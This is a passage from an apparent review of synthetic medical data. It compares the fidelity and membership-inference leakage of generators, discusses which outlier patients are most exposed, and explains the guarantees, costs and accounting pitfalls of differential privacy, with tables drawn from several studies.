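If the disease affects one person in 1,000, B has its frequency right and a match is weak evidence that the man took part. If it affects one in a million, B makes it 1,000 times too common and a match nearly proves that he did. B therefore leaks most about him when copying his record does least for fidelity. The hospital can look up how common a known disease is, but probably not how common an unusual combination of diagnoses is.

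Generator A reveals nothing about the man, but researchers who use its file will find no cases of his disease. Neither problem shows up in an average. Even in the one-in-a-million case, B's average attack AUC would be 0.5003 if an attack could only guess about the other 999 patients. A's error in the frequency of the disease is at most a tenth of a percentage point in either case.

Ideally, a generator would produce synthetic patients who have the disease but don't otherwise resemble the man. With only one case, it can't separate the features caused by the disease from his other features.

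### Ten people at a time

In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) attacked individual records from Texas hospital discharges and a US census, at a time when many companies and researchers presented synthetic data as private by design. Each training set had 1,000 records. From each source, they picked five people at random and five with rare categories or extreme values, such as very high hospital charges. They ran a shadow-model attack on each person's record, using summary statistics of the synthetic data.

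The attack's membership advantage was close to zero for the people picked at random. For four of the five unusual Texas patients, the average advantage was above 0.2 with all three generators that lacked formal privacy protection. For one of these patients, it was above 0.995 with CTGAN.

Nobody could have predicted who would be exposed. On the census data, when the generator drew each feature separately, an attack using simple statistics had an advantage of 0.36 on the most exposed person. When the attack used correlations, the highest advantage rose above 0.68, and a different person was the most exposed.

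The losses in utility were just as erratic. Real samples had average accommodation charges of $9,000 to $11,000, but synthetic data from a Bayesian network averaged $218,000 to $232,000. The generator needed a range for each column, and Stadler and colleagues had taken the ranges from a different year's patients. Taking them from the training patients cut the error from about $215,000 to $9,000. But one training patient with a very large bill can then set the top of a range. With ranges taken this way, the attack had an advantage of at least 0.65 against three of the five unusual patients, even with differentially private versions of the generator.

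They also measured how much one patient's record helps a program predict a similar patient's risk of death. After ordinary anonymisation, including one of the unusual patients raised accuracy for a similar patient by 19 percentage points. With a differentially private Bayesian network, the gain was only 2 points, because the method protected the unusual patient largely by suppressing what made the record informative.

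Ten people per dataset are too few to show how many patients in a large hospital are at risk. Later studies, including the comparison with German insurance claims described earlier, have confirmed that unusual people tend to be more exposed. The German comparison gives less support to Stadler and colleagues' broader conclusion that synthetic data offers no better trade-off than anonymisation, because which method did better depended on the adversary and the analysis.

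### Finding the most exposed records

In *Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guépin and colleagues, 2023), a shadow-model attack on one record took between 1.5 and 6 hours. Attacking every record in a training set of 1,000 could take 250 days, so testers usually have to choose which records to attack.

Meeus and colleagues score each record by its average distance to its five nearest neighbours in the real data, and attack the records with the highest scores. They compare this method with three other ways of selecting ten people. Synthpop, one of the two generators, draws each variable in turn using decision trees. The table gives the average attack AUC.

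| Selection method | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | US census, Synthpop | US census, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.732 | 0.535 | 0.613 | 0.618 |
| A rare or extreme value | 0.802 | 0.644 | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| Lowest probability if features were independent | 0.790 | 0.731 | 0.742 | 0.787 |
| Distance to five nearest neighbours | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.804 | 0.810 |

The two older methods don't account for how features combine, so they would miss a 25-year-old with dementia in a file with many young adults and dementia patients. The distance score would flag that patient because they have no close neighbours.

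Typical people were also at risk, as the average AUC with Synthpop was 0.73 for people picked at random from the UK census. The distance score missed many of the exposed records that Yao and colleagues found by attacking a whole training set, so it is better for finding serious problems quickly than for showing that everyone else is safe.

### Removing them can expose others

A hospital that knows which patients are most exposed might drop them from the training data and retrain. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* with image classifiers trained on 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles.

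At a false positive rate of 0.01%, their attack identified 1.5% of the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 least exposed images. They removed the other 5,000 and retrained the model, expecting the rate for the remaining images to stay at 0.1%, but it rose to 0.6%. Removing the most exposed images therefore helped much less than expected. Removing 5,000 random images instead made almost no difference to the attack, so the smaller training set did not cause the rise.

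Outliers had been less exposed when the data contained others like them. Carlini and colleagues examined the ten images whose exposure had risen most. For each, removing just 25 particular images produced more than half of the increase in the attack's advantage.

The same could happen in a hospital. If two patients in the training set have the same rare disease, a synthetic case of it doesn't reveal whether either one in particular took part. If one withdraws consent and the hospital retrains the model without that patient's record, any synthetic case of the disease from the new model points to the other patient. Carlini and colleagues studied this effect in classifiers, and Meeus and colleagues leave open whether it also occurs with synthetic data.

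*Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping unusual patients but giving them less weight. The method uses a tenth of its epsilon to estimate how unusual each record is, then builds the generator from noisy, weighted statistics. Halving a record's weight halves the limit on what those statistics can reveal about it.

The measured benefit was small. On simulated data with an epsilon of 4, the attack's AUC for the most unusual tenth of records fell from 0.88 to 0.86. On real data, there were modest gains for a breast-cancer dataset and no consistent gains for census or credit records. Reducing a record's weight also makes the generator less accurate about people like that patient.

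### Fingerprints in medical images

It is hard to tell from ordinary scans whether a generator has learned a rare feature or copied a patient who has it. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?*, made this testable by adding artificial "fingerprints" to training images. A fingerprint might be a grey disc or a medical device blended in from another patient's X-ray.

One classifier detects whether the fingerprint appears in each generated image, and another detects whether the image shows the original patient. If both are positive, the generator has copied the image. If only the fingerprint is detected, the generator has learned it and can reproduce it in images of new patients. If the fingerprint never appears in any generated image, the generator has not retained it.

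*A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* extends these tests. In one experiment, the researchers put a fingerprint in a single chest X-ray, trained diffusion models on sets of different sizes and generated 30,000 images from each model. The middle column shows how many copies of that X-ray there would be if the model reproduced every training image equally often.

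| Training X-rays | Copies expected | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| 875 | 34.3 | 47 |
| 1,750 | 17.1 | 5 |
| 3,500 | 8.6 | 1 |
| 7,001 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 14,003 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 28,007 | 1.1 | 0 |

The model copied the patient when trained on few images, but lost the ability to generate the feature when trained on more. The last row is weak evidence of this loss, because chance alone would give zero about a third of the time, compared with about 1% of the time for 7,001 X-rays.

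A model may still be able to reproduce a training image even when no copies are found. The team added noise to the fingerprinted X-ray and had each model remove it. The model trained on 7,001 X-rays still restored the same patient's image from about 72% of the way through the noising process, close to the 75% reached by the model trained on 875.

Next, they trained models on 38,493 X-rays, using the short conclusions of radiologists' reports as captions. Four fingerprints appeared in 1, 5, 10 and 20 images. In one run the fingerprinted images had the most unusual captions, and in another they shared a very common caption. The team then generated X-rays from the same captions.

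| Training images with the fingerprint | Fingerprints expected | Found with unusual captions | Of these, copies | Found with a common caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 47 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 111 | 108 | 0 |
| 20 | 200 | 195 | 180 | 0 |

An unusual caption retrieved particular patients' images. With the common caption, the model lost a feature that patients shared, even though it appeared in 20 of the 50 images with that caption.

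When the model received only a diagnosis label, it came closest to real learning on the rarest label. Of the 38 images with the most frequent fingerprint, 16 didn't match a training patient, but those 16 were blurry. The paper recommends avoiding unusual captions for sensitive data and checking that medically important rare features are preserved.

Its conclusion that diffusion models don't reproduce unique fingerprints fits the caption experiments but not the 47 copies from the smallest set of X-rays. The fingerprints are also unrelated to the rest of the image, whereas a real disease often affects several parts of a scan and shares signs with more common diseases. This might help a generator learn the disease without copying.

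### The case for leaving rare patients out

One reply is that a privacy method is supposed to forget rare cases. *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025) gives this some support. Protecting rare values shielded the two most exposed people in a US census dataset about as well as differential privacy with an epsilon of 1. Many rare details, such as a swallowed ring, also have little research value, so removing them loses almost nothing useful.

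A rare disease is different, because it may be the reason researchers wanted the data. Patients with the disease would contribute their records and get no research in return. The same applies to ethnic minorities who make up a small part of a hospital's patients. Synthetic images can help such groups when generators represent them. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* reports that adding synthetic images to real ones made diagnosis more accurate for underrepresented groups. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found smaller disparities between demographic groups.

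Suppression is therefore easiest to defend for details that identify people but have no medical use, and for diseases with only one or two cases, from which nobody could learn much. Researchers who need those cases could apply for supervised access to the real records. With a group of 20 or 200 patients, a generator may have enough data to learn what they have in common, so omitting them is an avoidable failure. In either case, the hospital should say which groups are missing, or researchers may mistake their absence for a medical finding.

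### Reporting fidelity and leakage for the same patients

Asiaee and colleagues recommend publishing utility for subgroups alongside privacy results. Both need to cover the same groups, because an attack that finds no members of a rare-disease group is reassuring if the synthetic data represent the disease well, but means little if they contain no cases.

The hospital should define the groups before training, using medical or demographic criteria. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that "subgroup" can also mean a cluster in a fitted model or a rare region of the data, and neither necessarily matches a group doctors care about. For each group, the report should give the number of training patients, the group's share of the real and synthetic data, and the accuracy of a model trained on the synthetic data and tested on real patients from that group.

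The attack should also compare training patients with patients from the same group who were not in the training data. Otherwise, an attack that flags everyone with a rare disease would find every training patient who has it while wrongly flagging few outsiders overall, even if the synthetic data leaked nothing. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) targets chosen groups in this way because risk concentrated in a group matters more in an audit than average risk.

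Small groups make both results imprecise. If an attack identifies none of 12 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 22%. Shadow-model attacks help because they measure each person's risk directly. The hospital may have to withhold results for the smallest groups, since publishing a result for a group of one would confirm that the patient was in the training set.

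## What does differential privacy cost in fidelity, and what does it guarantee?

Attack tests are least precise for very small groups, which often contain the patients most at risk. Differential privacy (DP) instead limits in advance how much any attack, including one not yet invented, can learn about any one person in the training set. The training program does this by adding random noise, which makes the synthetic data less faithful.

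### The definition and what it limits

Take two training sets that differ in one patient: D includes a particular man and D′ does not. A method A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, no output can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the man as without him.

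For the set of outputs that lead an adversary to answer "he was in", the definition gives TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, where TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates. Applied to the answer "he was out", it gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives a limit on membership advantage:

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Yeom and colleagues earlier proved a looser limit of e^ε − 1, which does not constrain attacks once epsilon passes 0.69. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) traces how later work tightened it to the formula above. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) credits the formula to Humphries and colleagues and notes that an attack can reach this tighter limit in some cases. The table shows what the definition allows when delta is zero.

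| Epsilon | Highest membership advantage | Most members found when 1% of outsiders are wrongly flagged | Highest chance that a person was in the data, if it was 1% beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 55% | 36% |
| 7 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 92% |

An epsilon of 1 gives stronger protection than the maximum attack advantage of 0.46 suggests, because an attack can reach that advantage only by wrongly flagging many people whose records were not in the training data. An epsilon of 4 still rules out some attacks, but 7 rules out almost none.

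Delta allows for failures, and it needs to be much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of patients. A program that published the full record of one patient chosen at random would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero and a delta of 1/N.

### Why a large epsilon often works in practice

Companies often use an epsilon of 7 or more, and known attacks on the resulting models usually fail. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes these failures to real adversaries rarely knowing as much as the privacy guarantee allows for. The guarantee has to hold even against someone who knows every other record in the training set.

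Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its 1,000 patients have diabetes, with enough noise for an epsilon of 4. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.35. An adversary wants to know whether one man is included in that count. If the adversary knows the other 999 diagnoses, they need to distinguish a count of, say, 299 from 300, and will be right about 93% of the time. If they know only that 30% of the population has diabetes, they will be right about 51% of the time, because the true count could easily be 290 or 310 whether or not the man is included.

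Lowy and colleagues model the second kind of adversary as someone who knows a pool of people from which the hospital drew half at random. For one standard DP method and some pools, the epsilon that applied to this adversary was 75 times smaller than the official one. In those cases, an adversary facing an official epsilon of 7.5 can guess correctly at most 52.5% of the time.

The protection was weaker when the pool contained outliers. It also assumes that the adversary knows little about the hospital's records, which would no longer be true of someone who later obtained most of them through a data breach. With a small epsilon, differential privacy's limit holds whether or not such a breach occurs.

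### Noise in the gradients

The most common way to train a neural network with DP is to limit each patient's effect on the network and mask it with random noise. At each step, the program picks a random batch of patients and calculates each one's gradient, the change to the network's parameters that would most reduce the loss on that patient. It shortens any gradient longer than a set length, adds up the gradients, adds random noise to the sum and uses the result to update the network. The program also keeps a running tally of epsilon, which it calculates from the number of steps, the noise level and the share of patients in each batch.

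Suppose the maximum length is 1, the batch has 100 patients and the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over the batch reduces that standard deviation to 0.01. In a network with a million parameters, however, the noise vector has a length of about 10, while the averaged gradient has a length of at most 1. Training can still make progress because the noise partly cancels over many steps, but each step uses some of the privacy budget.

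Differentially private training best preserves strong patterns that all patients share. The network fits rare patients badly, so their gradients tend to be long and the training program shortens them. Training preserves weak correlations less well because the network needs many consistent steps to learn them.

A hospital with 100 times as many patients can use batches 100 times larger at about the same epsilon, which reduces the length of the noise in the example from 10 to 0.1.

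### Noise in the votes

PATE-GAN splits patients into separate groups and trains one discriminator, called a teacher, on each group. The teachers vote on whether each synthetic record looks real, and PATE-GAN adds noise to the vote count. Another discriminator, the student, learns from the noisy results, and the generator trains only against the student. Since each patient belongs to one group, their data can affect only one teacher's votes.

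With 690 patients and ten teachers, each teacher trains on 69 patients, too few to learn how a few hundred variables relate. If only one patient has a rare disease, nine of the ten teachers train on no cases of it and will probably vote that any synthetic case is fake, so the generator learns to avoid the disease. With a larger cohort, the hospital can give each teacher more patients or train more teachers. Adding teachers makes the noise less likely to overturn the majority vote.

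### Noise in the counts

The third method adds noise to simple tables of counts. PrivBayes uses part of its epsilon to choose which variables to link in a Bayesian network and the rest to add noise to the counts for each link. It then draws synthetic patients from the noisy network. Later methods also select some small tables, add noise to their counts and find a distribution that fits the noisy counts. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), methods of this kind still dominate DP synthesis of tabular data.

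These methods lose any relation that they don't measure. They also reproduce rare combinations poorly, especially in small cohorts. If a program splits an epsilon of 1 equally among 20 tables, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 28. In a cohort of 1,000, a combination found in 0.5% of patients has a count of only 5, which the noise hides. In a cohort of 100,000, the count is 500 and the noise is small by comparison.

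The noise also creates synthetic patients with combinations of values that no real patient has. Suppose one of the tables has 200 such combinations, and the program sets negative counts to zero. The noise would add about 2,000 patients across these combinations. In a cohort of 1,000, about two thirds of the synthetic patients would have one of them, and the distribution would look almost uniform. In a cohort of 100,000, only about 2% would have one.

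With any of these methods, the error that DP noise adds to a simple statistic is inversely proportional to the number of patients, while sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Quadrupling the cohort cuts the DP error to a quarter but the sampling error only to a half. In a large enough cohort, DP therefore adds less error to that statistic than sampling does.

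### The test on Alzheimer's, cancer and hospital records

Adams, Birkenbihl and colleagues (2025), in *On the fidelity versus privacy and utility trade-off of synthetic patient data*, compared five generators on three datasets. The Alzheimer's dataset had 690 patients and 239 variables recorded over several visits. The other two had 18 variables each. One covered 50,000 Texas hospital patients, and the other covered more than 40,000 Germans with an aggressive brain tumour.

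The scores below come from the December 2024 preprint *On the Trade-Off between Fidelity, Utility and Privacy of Synthetic Patient Data*, which tested a Bayesian network, its DP counterpart PrivBayes, PATE-GAN, and VAMBN with and without DP. VAMBN combines variational autoencoders with a Bayesian network and was designed for clinical studies with repeated visits. Its DP version uses clipped, noisy gradients. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher being better. The first number in each cell measures how well individual variables match the real data, and the second measures how well correlations match.

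| Generator | Alzheimer's | Texas hospitals | Brain tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 85 / 18 | 76 / 44 | 96 / 82 |
| PrivBayes (DP) | 44 / 3 | 62 / 19 | 70 / 61 |
| PATE-GAN (DP) | 40 / 0 | 35 / 9 | 70 / 0 |
| VAMBN | 87 / 73 | 91 / 52 | 94 / 71 |
| VAMBN with DP | 85 / 3 | 84 / 36 | 94 / 58 |

On the Alzheimer's data, differential privacy barely affected how well VAMBN reproduced individual variables, but the correlation score fell from 73 to 3. This dataset has 28,441 pairs of variables and only 690 patients. On the two datasets with more patients, which have 153 pairs each, the correlation score fell by 16 and 13 points. These results fit the theory, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to having more patients and how much to having fewer variables.

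Differential privacy (DP) had little effect on individual variables in VAMBN, but it lowered the Bayesian network's score for them by 14 to 41 points. Adams and colleagues' conclusion that DP has little effect on individual variables is therefore too general. Even a hospital that only wants to publish accurate totals has to choose its DP method carefully.

Adams and colleagues limited the utility tests to VAMBN. Without DP, a program trained on its synthetic Alzheimer's data detected cognitive impairment with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.90 for real data. Survival predictions for brain tumours were almost as good as with real data, but predictions for the Texas patients were much worse. They call the DP version of the Alzheimer's data effectively useless for such tasks, which is a reasonable inference from its correlation score of 3.

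The privacy tests showed no evident breach, with or without differential privacy. A shadow-model attack had an average advantage of about zero, and the risk of inferring attributes from synthetic data stayed below 0.2. Conventionally anonymised data preserved correlations best but had an inference risk of up to 0.8 on the Texas data.

This is weak evidence that DP was unnecessary. The team attacked only six records per dataset, the three furthest from the centre of the data and three near it. On the Texas data, the attack did better on the outliers when the generator had no DP or only weak DP. On the Alzheimer's data, where DP did the most damage, the results varied widely between runs. Adams and colleagues say that the attack works poorly with so many variables and so few patients.

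Their settings also make the DP results look slightly stronger than they were. Delta was 1/N, which would permit publishing one random patient's record. Epsilon ranged up to 5, which allows a membership inference advantage of up to 0.99.

### Five generators with and without noise

Hernandez, Osorio-Marulanda and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health*, trained five kinds of generator, each both without DP and with an epsilon of 1. They used records of 1,232 leukaemia patients, 31,169 people in a stroke dataset and 56,000 in a cardiovascular disease dataset. Two of the generators are copulas, which model each variable separately and then the dependence between them. The nonparametric copula estimates both from the data, while the Gaussian copula assumes a bell-shaped dependence.

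Each cell shows the result without DP and then with it. The correlation error is the average difference between real and synthetic correlations. The membership score comes from a simple distance attack. The ideal value for both the error and the score is 0.

| Generator | Correlation error, leukaemia | Correlation error, cardiovascular | Membership score, leukaemia | Membership score, cardiovascular |
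|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric copula | 0.062 → 0.063 | 0.012 → 0.013 | 0.306 → 0.065 | 0.394 → 0.082 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.067 → 0.156 | 0.041 → 0.115 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.030 → 0.000 |
| CTGAN | 0.101 → 0.098 | 0.079 → 0.077 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.041 → 0.075 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.119 → 0.105 | 0.157 → 0.206 | 0.002 → 0.000 | 0.006 → 0.012 |
| Diffusion model | 0.243 → 0.123 | 0.159 → 0.207 | 0.003 → 0.001 | 0.002 → 0.004 |

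Hernandez and colleagues found that differential privacy (DP) usually reduced fidelity and utility without clearly reducing measured privacy risk, and they question whether it is justified. But four of the five generators already scored close to zero on the membership inference attack without DP, so DP could hardly have improved their scores.

The nonparametric copula was the only generator that leaked badly, so it gives the most informative comparison. On the cardiovascular data, DP cut its membership score by almost four fifths. The correlation error barely changed, and classifiers trained on the output were about as accurate as before, although predictions of numerical variables got worse. On the stroke data, DP lowered the membership score only from 0.56 to 0.30 and more than tripled the correlation error. A score of 0.30 is within what an epsilon of 1 allows.

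The results on the smallest dataset are harder to explain. DP should have reduced fidelity most there, but it improved the diffusion model and hardly affected CTGAN. The study did not test why. All the generators ran with default settings, so the diffusion model without DP may have trained badly. CTGAN may have learned so little from 1,232 patients that the noise had little to destroy, or its DP version may have added less noise than an epsilon of 1 requires.

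### When even a weak guarantee is expensive

Winzell, Arvidsson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research*, varied epsilon much more widely. In one experiment, they fitted Bayesian networks to 18 variables from 1,925 patients and trained a classifier on the resulting synthetic patients. The table shows the classifier's AUC on real patients for predicting diagnosis and for predicting whether a brain scan shows amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease.

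| Training data | Diagnosis | Amyloid |
|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 0.869 | 0.868 |
| Synthetic, no DP | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| Epsilon 200 | 0.855 | 0.776 |
| Epsilon 50 | 0.843 | 0.679 |
| Epsilon 10 | 0.720 | 0.540 |
| Epsilon 5 | 0.650 | 0.513 |

An epsilon of 200 gives no practically useful privacy guarantee, but it already made amyloid much harder to predict. Diagnosis remained predictable until epsilon fell below 50. How much fidelity is lost to differential privacy therefore depends heavily on what is being predicted, even within one cohort. Amyloid prediction may depend on a few links between variables, which noise can easily hide.

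As epsilon fell, the distributions became more uniform, as expected from the example with empty combinations. A uniform spread of scan values has an average above the cut-off for a positive scan, so in some synthetic cohorts almost everyone had amyloid.

These networks come from an older implementation of PrivBayes, and newer methods may achieve better fidelity at the same epsilon. With an epsilon of 10, a diffusion model trained with noisy gradients did much better than the Bayesian networks on amyloid (0.726 against 0.540) but worse on diagnosis (0.680 against 0.720). In a second cohort of 3,593 people, its synthetic patients were almost useless for predicting amyloid at every epsilon from 1 to 100. Since the noise is much lower at 100, Winzell and colleagues are probably right that the cohort was too small for a neural network regardless of the noise.

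### Learning from public data first

A generator that first trains on public images learns edges, textures and shapes without using any of the privacy budget, so it needs fewer noisy training steps on the private patient images. *DPImageBench* (2025) found that this pretraining consistently improved the fidelity and utility of diffusion models on a standard set of small photographs with an epsilon of 10, but its effect on GANs varied.

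Hospitals without suitable public images can first train a diffusion model on simple features of their private ones. *From Easy to Hard* (2025) extracts a few noisy "central images" that capture these features, warms up the model on them, and then trains it on the private images with noisy gradients. This improved fidelity by 33.1% over the previous best method that used only private data, but improved utility by only 2.1%. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) added a private warm-up to methods that already used public images. With an epsilon of 1, the results were mixed, so the benefits of public images and a private warm-up don't simply add up.

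For text, Ponomareva and colleagues report that fine-tuning a language model with differential privacy gives the best synthetic documents if there is enough private text and computing power. Private Evolution instead leaves the model unchanged. It generates many samples and repeatedly steers generation towards the samples that most resemble the private data, so a hospital can use it even with a model that it can only query.

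These methods, together with larger cohorts, are the best reason to think that the fidelity lost to DP is shrinking. Pretraining lets a model do much of its learning on data that need no protection, and the remaining noise matters less as the number of patients grows. But most of the image results come from ordinary photographs, which have little in common with CT scans. Public medical images are more similar, but they also come from patients, and the guarantee doesn't cover anyone whose scan is in the pretraining data.

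The evidence on medical images is mixed. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT* (2026) says, citing earlier work, that DP typically degrades them, but private training slightly improved the lung scans in the competition described earlier. The chest CT paper also points out a gap in the guarantee for its own method, which creates new scans from compressed versions of a hospital's scans. Training the generator with DP would protect only the scans used in training, not the ones the hospital feeds in afterwards.

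### Do generators with DP leak through dense clusters?

Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi's *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) makes a more serious criticism of DP. It says that synthetic data can reveal who was in the training set even when the generator is differentially private. Their attack draws many synthetic records, groups them into clusters and takes the most central record of each. They then measure how close these records are to real ones, and count a small distance as leakage.

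They tested six generators, two of them with DP, on data about income, bank marketing, telephone customers and drug use, but no hospital records. Every generator trained on the full dataset, and without a holdout set it is impossible to tell membership in the training data apart from facts about the population. If many people in a city are 70, take blood-pressure tablets and have diabetes, a good generator will produce a cluster of such people. The record at its centre will closely resemble many residents, and equally closely whether or not they ever visited the hospital. A fair test would compare the distances to people in the training set with the distances to people outside it, as Platzer and Reutterer do.

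The study's results are also inconsistent. According to its summary, fewer than 10% of central records from the DP generators came within a distance of 0.1 of a real person. But according to its table of distances for the income data, about 90% of those from PrivBayes came within 0.052. On that data, PrivBayes records were closer to real people than records from CTGAN, which has no DP. On most of the other data, records from the DP generators were further from real people than those from most of the other generators.

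Clustering a file cannot weaken a valid DP guarantee, because any calculation on the output is subject to the same limit as the output. If a clustering attack identified members more often than epsilon allows, that would show the program had a fault. A dense cluster can still harm people by revealing something about a small community, such as a high rate of HIV in one village, but DP isn't designed to prevent that.

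### Mistakes that weaken the guarantee

The stated epsilon covers only the steps that the developers counted, so faults in other steps can expose patients. Stadler and colleagues showed that taking ranges from the training patients' data exposed a person with an extreme bill. The gene-expression benchmark had a similar gap in its privacy accounting.

Choosing a generator's settings can also leak information about patients. Winzell and colleagues tuned their diffusion model separately for each dataset and each epsilon. Every trial run uses the patients' data again, so an epsilon that covers only the final run understates the total. Publishing data from several generators also raises the total. If a hospital trains 20 generators on the same patients' data, each with an epsilon of 1, and publishes a file from each, the total epsilon is 20 by the simplest calculation. Drawing more files from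 the same generator does not increase epsilon.

Developers also have to decide whether the guarantee covers each image slice or each patient. The lung-scan competition had 10,000 slices from 149 patients, or about 67 each. A program that protects each slice with an epsilon of 1 could leave a patient with an epsilon of about 67, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection.

Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much data each person contributes, checking every component of the system, tracking where the synthetic data go, and testing the result with attacks even when the mathematics is sound.

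### Whether patients need it

Ponomareva and colleagues argue for DP on the grounds that nobody can foresee every way of attacking a dataset or linking it to other data. A hospital cannot recall a file once people have downloaded it, and testing the file against today's attacks doesn't show that it will withstand the better ones that will follow.

The opposing argument is that known attacks already fail when the training set is large, so the noise harms research without any benefit. The intensive-care audit and the results of Adams and Hernandez and their colleagues support this. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* reports AUCs of 0.496 to 0.502 for shadow-model attacks on a GAN and a VAE across four diseases. Bad synthetic data can also hurt patients, for example if a DP cohort no longer shows the link between a drug and a side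 effect.

Both arguments are weaker than they look when epsilon is large. A hospital that chooses an epsilon of 10 to preserve the correlations in its data has almost no formal guarantee, so it depends on attack tests much as a hospital without DP does. The noise may well improve privacy, but only testing can show how much. The first argument really supports an epsilon of around 1 or less, where the loss of fidelity is greatest.

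Known attacks fail most reliably on large training sets with few variables per patient, but DP also reduces fidelity least there. A hospital with 50,000 patients and 18 variables could probably use a small epsilon without losing much fidelity, and gain some protection against future attacks and for its most unusual patients. The main exception is research on rare diseases or small subgroups, which the noise would still hide.

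When a dataset has only a few hundred patients and hundreds of variables, attacks are more likely to work and differential privacy is more likely to ruin the synthetic data. If researchers need correlations from such a dataset, supervised access to the real records is probably safer than publishing a synthetic file with a large epsilon, and more useful than publishing one with a small epsilon.

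## Which changes to a generator improve fidelity or usefulness without more leakage?

Differential privacy usually protects patients but lowers fidelity. Researchers have proposed other changes that might make synthetic data more useful without exposing patients further, such as training the generator for one medical task or adjusting only a small part of an existing image model. The easiest way to judge such a change is to plot error against leakage, so that better generators are closer to the lower left corner.

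Suppose a hospital has tested five generators.

| Generator | Attack AUC | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.66 | 0.12 |

B leaks less than C and has a smaller error, so the hospital can discard C. D also beats E on both measures. No generator beats A, B or D on both, so these three make up the Pareto front. With hundreds of candidates, the hospital can find the front by sorting them from the lowest attack AUC to the highest and keeping each one whose error is smaller than that of every candidate before it.

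Switching from B to D moves along the front, because the error falls but leakage rises. A change shifts the front if it produces a generator that no existing one can match, such as one with an AUC of 0.55 and an error of 0.10. Recruiting more patients can shift the front, and so can stopping an image generator's training before it starts to copy its training images. A change that only improves on a poor generator can be mistaken for a shift. For example, a new method with an AUC of 0.655 and an error of 0.10 beats E on both measures, but the hospital would still do better with D.

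### Training for one task

A generator normally learns to imitate everything in a table, including relations that nobody will use. In *Fidelity-agnostic synthetic data generation improves utility while retaining privacy*, Achterberg, Haas and colleagues (2025) gave up this general resemblance to the real data. They trained a neural network to predict one variable, such as heart disease, and took the numbers from its last hidden layer, which mostly keep the information useful for that prediction. A variational autoencoder learned to generate new sets of these numbers, and a decoder converted them into a table with the original columns.

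A generator that reproduces fewer statistics could improve privacy because an adversary has fewer of them to search for traces of a patient. It could also overfit less to irrelevant details. However, the prediction network learns from the same patients, so it may overfit to their diagnoses and pass that overfitting on to the generator.

The team compared the method with four other generators on data about US census respondents, Taiwanese bank customers, Portuguese students and 303 heart patients. Across the four datasets, the method ranked significantly higher for utility than each of the others. The table shows the results for the heart patients, the only medical data. Utility is the average AUC of three kinds of diagnostic model, which was 0.895 when the models were trained on real patients.

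| Generator | Utility | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity-agnostic | 0.745 | 0.540 |
| CTGAN | 0.735 | 0.564 |
| TVAE | 0.714 | 0.547 |
| AdsGAN | 0.701 | 0.542 |
| DP-GAN | 0.573 | 0.560 |

The new method scored best on both utility and privacy, but its lead over CTGAN in utility is much smaller than the variation between runs, and the attack was too weak to rank the generators. The attack was a version of DOMIAS, which is density-based, and the dataset was so small that it had only about 30 outsiders to test on and about 30 reference patients. On the three larger datasets, every generator had an attack AUC between 0.498 and 0.514. DP-GAN, which trains with noisy gradients and produced almost useless data, had the two highest scores.

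Achterberg and colleagues found no significant difference in privacy between their method and the others, but this doesn't show that privacy stayed the same. For the heart patients and the students, their synthetic data ranked worst at preventing an adversary from predicting people's other attributes. That may reflect general patterns rather than leakage, since the test didn't include a comparison with people outside the training data.

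The method improves the trade-off between error and leakage, if at all, only when error is measured on the task chosen for training. On the census data, a classifier could tell the method's synthetic records from real ones almost perfectly. A hospital that trained the generator to produce data for predicting heart disease shouldn't expect that data to be reliable for studying kidney function.

### Rewarding a known result

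*Reward-Guided Generation Improves the Scientific Utility of Synthetic Biomedical Data* (Jackson, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, 2026) keeps general resemblance as a goal and adds a scientific one. It builds on RLSyn, the generator that did well on the diabetes data described earlier. RLSyn receives a reward for each record that its discriminator rates as realistic.

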